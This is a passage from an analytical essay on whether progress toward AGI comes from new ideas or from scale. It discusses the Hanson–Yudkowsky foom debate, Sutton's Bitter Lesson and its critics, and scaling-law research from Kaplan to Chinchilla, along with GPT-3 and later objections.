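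Hanson then asked how many insights the scenario would take. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought this overstated what his view required. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology. That is still between 7 and 20 doublings, and Hanson saw no sign in the history of AI of so many discoveries coming so close together. He thought researchers were rearranging a few old architectural concepts in systems that had too little content.

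Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the key insights and a head start of many years, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He was sympathetic to Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers by hand. He thought that getting human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy".

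The positions in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson only partly match those in the later debate about scaling. Yudkowsky expected hardware to matter a great deal, and asked his readers to imagine an AI that suddenly acquired a thousand times as much. Hanson doubted that AGI would come mainly from insight, but he expected people to supply its content piece by piece. Large language models learn from something close to raw data, which counts against Hanson's view. But millions of people wrote that data, which fits his claim that an AI would have to inherit large parts of the human stock of content.

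### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and DeepMind had first trained them on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and started with only the rules. It played against itself, searched possible continuations to improve on the moves the network suggested, and trained the network to suggest the improved moves. Within three days it was better than any human, and it later became the strongest version up to that point.

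In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and DeepMind's program got better when its designers discarded all of it. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge should prevent sudden gains, and specialised components from many companies should keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. Computer Go had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to strongly superhuman in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted he would have bet against progress that fast. He also acknowledged that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible, and that AlphaGo lacks whatever makes humans so general.

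Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, including methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, which are also superhuman. He had never claimed that researchers had found all the simple tools. He agreed that architecture matters a lot for a simple tool, but most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing that complexity. He thought the complexity of the most capable broad systems would be better evidence, though the human brain was arguably the only strong example.

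AlphaGo Zero shows that learning can replace human content in some domains. Go is a favourable one, because the rules allow unlimited practice and every game has a clear winner. Few tasks in the world economy are like that, so Hanson had good reason not to change his mind about breadth. The test he proposed has since produced stronger evidence against his view, since one fairly uniform kind of network now translates, programs and solves mathematical problems. He could answer that the complexity is still there, in billions of learned parameters. Even then, his case against sudden progress relied on people having to add that complexity piece by piece, and they did not have to.

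The result is hard to use as evidence for either insight or scale because DeepMind changed both. Its researchers found a simpler design that let them turn a great deal of computation into skill.

### Abilities that deep learning lacked

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, from January 2018, listed ten concerns and concluded that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. The concerns included that neural networks need huge amounts of data, transfer poorly to new situations and have no inherent way to tell causation from correlation. In one example, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Someone who hears this definition can work out at once whether they have any schmisters, because they have learned an abstract relation from a definition and perhaps one example.

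Arguments of this type have three premises: general intelligence requires a certain ability, neural networks lack it, and more computation and data would not supply it. The last premise needs the most support. A list of what networks could not do in 2018 does not establish it, because someone who expects scaling to work can accept the whole list.

The premise has a principled basis in the case of causation. A network trained only on past barometer readings and weather can learn that a falling barometer predicts a storm, but the same records would result whether the falling needle caused the storm or a drop in air pressure caused both. More records of the same kind will not show which is true. To learn that holding the needle up would not stop the storm, the network needs an experiment or a further assumption. But this limits what any method can learn from that kind of data. Text contains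 many reports of experiments, and a system that can act can run its own.

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) wrote that training sets can have billions of examples where a human may need only a handful, "so something is missing". He also described an image network, trained for self-driving cars, that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Humans do not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and because human vision has colour constancy, which makes a red object look red in both sunlight and shade. The network had not learned to do the same from tens of millions of training images.

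But a person who learns from a handful of examples has had a long preparation. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and a child has looked and listened for years before anyone explains a road sign. It would be fairer to compare a network's whole training with evolution and childhood together, then count how many examples the trained network needs to learn something new. In 2018 there was little evidence about how that number changes as networks grow, but GPT-3 provided some in 2020. Scaling has done well on the schmister test, since today's language models can use a new word from its definition.

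### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew one main conclusion from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*: general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a project to finish treats the available computing power as fixed, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton used the rule of thumb that computation doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. If expert knowledge gives a program an advantage equivalent to ten times as much computation, but also makes it too complicated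 to benefit from more, then at that pace a general method that does benefit catches up in about five years.

Sutton gave four cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the special structure of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search at large scale, with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
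| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s onwards, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks that build in little beyond convolution and some invariances |

Sutton saw the same pattern each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation. The lesson is bitter because the losing researchers had spent years on methods they cared about. After Kasparov's defeat, many computer-chess researchers objected that "brute force" was not how people played chess.

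Sutton identified two methods, search and learning, that seemed to scale without limit as computation increased. Search means examining many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. Learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience, as when a Go program plays itself and gradually learns which positions tend to win.

Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concluded that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover that complexity.

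"The Bitter Lesson" directly challenges hand-built content, and so challenges Cyc and the part of Hanson's view that relied on it. It also counts against adding a special mechanism for each ability that a network lacks. Its bearing on Yudkowsky's position is less clear, because Sutton rejects the hope that what a mind knows will be simple, but the method by which a mind learns might still be simple and undiscovered. The essay doesn't imply that researchers had all the general methods they would need.

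### How much the history can show

General methods are ideas that someone had to invent. One example is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped invent. He explained it using chess in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A chess program could wait until the end of a game to find out whether its moves were good, but learning that way is slow. So the program also learns to estimate its chance of winning from each position. If it captures a piece and the estimate rises from 50 to 60 percent, the rise immediately reinforces the moves that led to the capture. In the early 1990s Gerry Tesauro used this method in a backgammon program that played at the level of the world's best players. Sutton considers AlphaGo largely a scaled-up version of that work, with an innovation in how it searches. AlphaGo could therefore be credited partly to an old idea and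 partly to new hardware.

Sutton chose his examples after he knew which approach had won. A fair test would start with a list of problems, note which approach was ahead at several dates, and count how often each one led. Nielsen, a science writer, found that even the chess example is mixed. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature raised the value of a rook when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and according to Deep Blue's designers, it was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guessed that a program built in 1997 that learned only from self-play would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

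He also objected that "ultimately" might mean five years or a hundred. Researchers cannot use the lesson to decide what to work on this decade if it gives no date. Whenever expert knowledge is ahead, a defender can reply that computation has not caught up yet.

The bitter lesson has counterexamples. Nielsen noted that better algorithms, which people worked out through mathematical understanding, have contributed far more to factoring large integers than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Pocket calculators run on explicit rules of arithmetic, which fits Yudkowsky's parable. Nielsen thought that dismissing these as not AI problems defines AI as whatever people have trouble solving through understanding. Standard deep learning is also almost hopeless on some physics problems until researchers build in the relevant symmetries. The machine learning researcher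 Danilo Rezende suggested to Nielsen that the bitter lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Intelligence in general may well be such a case, which would make the lesson more relevant to AGI than the counterexamples imply.

Sutton did not forecast AGI in the essay. To draw that forecast from it, a reader would have to assume that some known method will keep improving all the way to general intelligence and that enough computation will be available. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and does not have to apply to the next 70.

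### Brooks's accounting of human effort

Brooks replied on 19 March 2019, six days after Sutton's essay. He mainly objected that Sutton counted only one kind of human ingenuity. People who stop building knowledge into a system directly may be doing the same intellectual work elsewhere.

Sutton had presented convolutional networks as systems with little built in, but Brooks argued that people had built a lot into them. A convolutional network passes the same small filter over every part of an image, so what it learns about an object in one corner applies everywhere else. A 3-by-3 filter has 9 weights. A layer that instead connected every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an output of the same size would need 100 million weights and would have to learn separately for each position. People designed the network to reuse the filter because they knew that objects can appear anywhere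 in a picture. Brooks estimated that making a network learn this itself would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

He found more hidden labour in the millions of labels people use to encode what a system should learn, and in the design of a network and training procedure for each new problem. The labels are a strong example for the image networks of 2019 but a weaker one for language models, which learn first from unlabelled text. His point about network design is also weaker now that developers use similar transformers for many tasks.

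Brooks's other objections were about resources. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, which he thought was an unsustainable way to make progress. Sutton's explanation depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Nielsen made the better forecast. He also expected Moore's law to fade gradually, but he guessed that computing power per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over several decades. He expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars on training a network, and more spending can keep training runs growing even when chips improve slowly.

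Brooks concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. That is sensible, but it does not show that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, because the ingenuity he described, in choosing architectures, preparing data and designing chips, is mostly work that a company can hire people to do.

A commenter on Brooks's post thought Brooks and Sutton were both right. In computer vision, learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones, but researchers were also making progress by building in the fact that an object stays the same when it turns or changes size. He wrote that the difficulty is finding constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones.

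### Sutton on language models

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify making language models larger, but Sutton has never fully agreed. He told Patel in 2025 that the models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected them to run short of such data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

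Sutton objects partly to what language models learn, which is to predict what a person would say. He wants a system that predicts what will happen if it acts, observes the result, and changes when it is wrong. He argued that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel replied that imitation could be a starting point, because a model trained on text gets some answers right and developers can then reward those answers with reinforcement learning. He mentioned that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

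Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, where the task is to find a proof, but thought the physical world was different because a system must learn the consequences of its actions there. He had no argument in principle against starting from human knowledge, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because people become attached to it and more scalable methods overtake them. He was extrapolating from the same hand-picked history as before. Language models also no longer learn only by imitation, since developers now routinely add reinforcement learning.

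Sutton objects more strongly to the fact that models stop learning after training. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before they release it. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but the conversation does not change its parameters the way experience changes an animal's brain. Sutton thinks continued learning is essential because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn the habits of particular colleagues and clients, which no training set contains.

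By 2026 he had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to work on this problem. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed called it an algorithmic gap. Updating a whole network on one new example at a time damages what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The programming company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on a large batch. Javed accepted that this counts as continual learning, but thought it inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific.

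Javed and Sutton propose a two-part remedy. The system learns a separate step size for each parameter, so that most parameters barely change and old knowledge survives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network in ordinary training loses its initial variety and gradually becomes less able to learn. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" this way. He and Javed have a commercial interest in that being true, and they have yet to show it at the scale of a large language model.

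Their programme is a search for a new idea, although people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to show that new ideas matter little. Sutton sees no conflict. He told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. Javed doubted that developers could add the programme's algorithms to an existing language model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the start. He expected that they would have to train a new network from scratch.

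## What did scaling laws and GPT-3 show?

Sutton argued from history and did not estimate how much a given amount of extra computation improves a system. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups estimated this by training the same kind of network at many sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and checking whether larger networks stayed on it. The best-known check was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020.

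### The evidence available in 2018

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they trained networks on successively larger slices of each dataset, using about 50 years' worth of time on graphics chips. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

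error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope β.

Existing theory mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between about −0.07 and −0.35. With an exponent of −0.5, four times as much data halves the error. For language models that predict whole words, the exponent was −0.0656, so halving the error takes about 39,000 times as much data. Improvement was regular but very slow, so a reader in 2018 could have found the result either encouraging or discouraging.

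Hestness and colleagues also compared different designs, and found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent. They thought a steeper line could bring immense gains for language, but they had found nothing that produced one. They wrote that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended larger datasets and more computation as a less risky complement. Their language models did not include transformers, which seem to have a steeper slope than LSTMs in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

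OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI named algorithmic innovation and data as the other two drivers of progress, and acknowledged that massive computation sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

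When MIRI explained its new research directions in November 2018, published evidence showed that error falls predictably with more data and that developers were buying computing power at an extraordinary rate. But this evidence concerned separate systems for separate tasks, so it gave little reason to expect that making one network larger would produce many abilities at once.

### Power laws for language models

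Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended the measurements to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained the models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, varying the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of the passages and the number of tokens processed at each step.

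They found three power laws for the loss L:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers). D is the number of training tokens. C is the computation in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). Each law applies when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the third also assumes that developers divide the computation well between model size and training data. The trends held over six orders of magnitude in parameters, more than two in data and eight in computation.

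Since 10^−0.050 is about 0.89, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Three successive tenfold increases would reduce a loss of 3.0 to 2.67, 2.38 and then 2.12. A thousand times the computation would thus lower perplexity from about 20 to about 8. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. The returns diminish, but predictably enough for a company to plan around them.

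The shape of the transformer made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The choice between a transformer and an LSTM mattered more. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use. So the finding that scale matters more than design applies to variations on the transformer, which was itself a recent invention.

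Kaplan and colleagues then calculated how to divide additional computation (C) between model size (N) and training data (D). They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, the model should be more than five times as large and trained on less than twice as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the laws could not hold forever, because a pure power law falls towards zero loss and text is never fully predictable. The laws were also inconsistent with one another at large scale. The loss predicted from computation would eventually drop below the lowest loss that the slowly growing dataset allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformers might have extracted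 all the reliable information in text by that point. They had no theory that explained the laws, and said that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 was deliberately built much like GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) kept the same architecture, except that some layers linked each token to only part of the preceding text. They also filtered their web data for quality, removed near-duplicates, added books and Wikipedia, and split the model across many chips. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion of GPT-3, describes the two models as functionally similar.

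| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books and Wikipedia |
| Natural Questions (factual questions), without fine-tuning | 4% | 14.6% to 29.9% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), without fine-tuning | 55 out of 100 | 81.5 to 85.0 out of 100 |

GPT-3 did not continue the growth in training computation that OpenAI had described. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Using this much computation to predict text was new in 2020, but OpenAI's trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, would have meant a more than 500-fold increase over the same period. A 2021 forum post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, concluded that the trend had ended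 around the time OpenAI published it.

Few-shot learning was the result that attracted the most attention. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, the text that GPT-3 continues. A prompt might list English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word. GPT-3 would then supply the French, without any change to its parameters.

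To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Larger models did better on almost every task, and their advantage was greater when the prompt included examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best earlier system had scored 68.0 percent. GPT-3, the largest of the eight models, scored 76.2 percent with no examples and 86.4 percent with several. Other researchers had recently pointed to slow gains on this test and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

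LAMBADA also gives a small example of an idea that works only at scale. Brown and colleagues presented the task as filling in a blank, so that the examples would show the model that the answer is one word. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 percent but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 percent.

GPT-3's other results were uneven. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 50.1 percent for a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters and 68.0 percent for a fine-tuned system that could look things up. On Natural Questions, fine-tuned systems scored much higher than GPT-3. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers. It could also use an invented word after seeing it defined once, which is close to what Marcus had tested with "schmister". It did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence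 follows from another.

Brown and colleagues called the improvement from examples "meta-learning", but used the term both for learning a new task from the prompt and for recognising one met in training. The table above therefore understates the uncertainty. Some of the gain may come from the model better understanding which task the prompt describes.

The loss stayed close to the power law for two more orders of magnitude of computation. This is good evidence that the large gain in breadth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 required no new principle. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because both models had obvious gaps and because the transformer and pretraining on raw text were only a few years old.

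### Chinchilla and the best way to scale

The advice to put most of a budget into larger models turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 models that they had trained at DeepMind, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. One was to fit the formula

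L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second term is the added loss from a limited number of parameters (N), and the third is the added loss from limited training data (D). Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed compute budget a larger N means a smaller D. The best choice of N and D minimizes the sum of the two added losses.

All three methods suggested increasing parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion, so that each grows as about C^0.5. If computation increases a thousandfold, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times as large, while an exponent of 0.5 implies one about 32 times as large. Developers had mostly followed Kaplan's advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion, had both been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

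Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it scored 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data, so the division of computation between model size and data does not explain the whole difference. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment with 10²¹ operations and the same settings for both models, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new rule beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's.

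The formula's published constants needed correction. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, and found that these values fitted them badly. One reason was that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The other was that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

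L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70. The main finding therefore held, and the mistake was in the one method that had disagreed somewhat with the other two.

Putting both models into the corrected formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

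| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. By the same formula, a model with about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half the computation. Dividing the budget better would therefore have doubled effective compute at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is another improvement whose compute multiplier depends on the budget.

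Researchers therefore had to discover the best way to scale, and for two years some of the best-funded laboratories got it wrong. The idea was modest, though, since Hoffmann and colleagues found it by running many experiments and plotting the results, and did not need a new theory of learning or intelligence.

The finding also weakened Kaplan's conjecture about a ceiling near 10,000 petaflop/s-days. The laws for data and computation contradicted each other there because data grew so slowly with computation under the earlier rule. If data grows as C^0.5, the law for data allows the loss to fall as about C^−0.048, almost as fast as the law for computation predicts, and the curves no longer cross where Kaplan and colleagues expected.

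Researchers took longer to agree on why the first rule had been wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the use of the same schedule for reducing the size of parameter changes in every run, regardless of its length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) started from a reproduction of Kaplan's law in which the best model size grew as C^0.88, then corrected its peculiarities one at a time. Counting the computation in the network's last layer reduced the exponent to 0.70, and correcting the warmup, an opening phase in which the parameter changes gradually get larger, reduced it to 0.60. Adjusting the optimizer for each scale removed the rest of the gap, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which also confirmed Chinchilla's rule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to Kaplan's choice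 to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. These details matter little at the sizes in the experiments, but they change the exponent, so their effect grows when the law is applied to models thousands of times larger.

### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 led some people to a much broader conclusion. Gwern's essay defends what he calls the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached. If this is right, AGI needs more resources and perhaps many small improvements, but no undiscovered principle.

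Gwern considered GPT-3 crude because it used an architecture from 2018, learned only from text, and had no component designed for learning from examples. It learned from examples anyway, and performance was still improving with size along the same trend. This surprised him, since he had expected returns to be falling off by about 100 billion parameters. He reasoned that if such a system gained so much from size alone, larger and better-designed ones should gain a good deal more. The money was available too, because GPT-3 was expensive for an academic laboratory but cheap compared with a large government project.

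Gwern also proposed a mechanism by which a network could learn general procedures. At first, the easiest way for a network to reduce its loss on sums in its training text is to memorise the answers. But a large enough collection of text contains too many different sums to memorise. At some point a general procedure for addition takes up less of the network than a list of answers, and training favours the procedure. He thought the same pressure could produce more general abilities, including learning from a prompt.

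This gives a reason why prediction might lead to understanding without anyone designing for it. Marcus had left this out of his argument from missing abilities. But it does not show how much text or computation each ability requires. A procedure for addition is short and text contains many sums, whereas evidence for some other skill might be so rare that memorising or guessing remains easier at any affordable scale. Gwern saw this gap and asked how anyone could predict what would emerge and when.

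Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later gave a more cautious account of the change. He recalled that around 2011 the field seemed mainly to lack better algorithms, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. The GPT-3 paper described a model that would improve at many practical tasks simply by being made bigger and trained. He now knew exactly how he would use the larger computer, and better algorithms had become a bonus, though he added that this might not last forever.

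The evidence supports Karpathy's account of what limited progress in 2020 well, but the scaling hypothesis is about all the progress needed to reach AGI. One can accept his account and still expect a lack of ideas to limit progress again later.

### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss over all the tokens in a large body of text, and most individual skills affect very few of those tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, its loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01. This lowers the average loss by less than 0.00005, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned arithmetic.

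In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern used the same argument to explain why a model memorises a huge number of facts before it makes much progress in reasoning: facts help with prediction constantly, while correct reasoning helps only occasionally. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes. They compared this to economic growth, which can look steady in total without showing which technologies are behind it.

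Loss can be only loosely connected to benchmark performance, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The corrected scaling formula predicts that their losses differ by little more than 1 percent, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It scored 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics but 5 points lower in college mathematics. In 2021, a panel of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

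The laws also describe only the method and data they were fitted to, and even changing the tokenizer alters the constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives an example from research on repeating text when new text runs out. An earlier group had used Chinchilla's constants and concluded that developers in this situation should prefer smaller models and more passes through the data. Refitting the constants to that group's runs reversed the recommendation, although both sets of runs used the same public collection of web text. Chinchilla's three-term formula is a useful summary, but there is no reason to think it is a law of nature. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical models predict Chinchilla's own data better than the formula does.

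A fitted curve therefore cannot show whether AGI needs a new idea. A different method might have a lower or steeper curve, and measuring transformers would not reveal it. A transformer that reached E would not necessarily be an AGI either. That depends on how much of intelligence is needed to predict text, and on how close to E a model must get before the important abilities appear.

### An objection from 2021

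The last of these uncertainties was the basis of a careful objection to the scaling hypothesis. In a draft from July 2021, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more computation and data, without new concepts.
2. This could continue until only the true unpredictability of text is left.
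3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps but not the fourth. They establish that some sufficiently large model would be very capable, but the necessary increase might be a factor of 10 or a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The abilities that matter might depend on the last tiny sliver of avoidable loss.

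Enthusiasts mostly supported the fourth step by pointing out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought prompts were a poor way to show this. When a larger model does better with a few examples, it may be better at the task or better at guessing which task the examples represent. Fine-tuning removes this ambiguity, because the model learns from training what it should do. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a transformer some 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to show most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.

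From this, nostalgebraist predicted that scaling would mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Future models would be very useful but not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of it.

The criticism of the evidence was sound, and the GPT-3 paper left open what few-shot learning was. But a flaw in the evidence for a claim is not evidence against it, and the comparison with BERT supported both of nostalgebraist's alternatives equally. When publishing the draft in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. One addendum acknowledged that a method of tuning prompts automatically had made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size, though nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

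The forecast about reasoning failed. Chinchilla's results came four months later, and language models have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to describe as a more reliable version of something GPT-2 could do. It is less clear how far this counts against the objection to the fourth step, because nostalgebraist doubted how much each reduction in pretraining loss would improve capabilities, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the later gain to other stages of training. Those stages would probably have achieved little on a model the size of GPT-2, though.

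Gwern's own record is mixed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he recalled that many people had dismissed GPT-3 as a disappointment in 2020 but called its success obvious two years later. He correctly expected scaling to keep improving models. He also expected that large models would learn continually once developers trained them on new experience as it arrived, and that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images. In notes he added in 2025, he wrote that developers were not yet using continual learning, and that the claim about images remained unproven because researchers had abandoned the work. He had also allowed for surprises, noting that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, had gone from obscurity to dominance within two years and that he knew of nobody who had seen a reason to expect it.

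## How much of the progress since 2019 came from new ideas?

A scaling law describes how one method performs at many sizes. To measure what new methods add, researchers compare how much computation methods from different years need to reach the same result. Their answers depend heavily on the performance measure and on the amount of computation at which they compare the methods.

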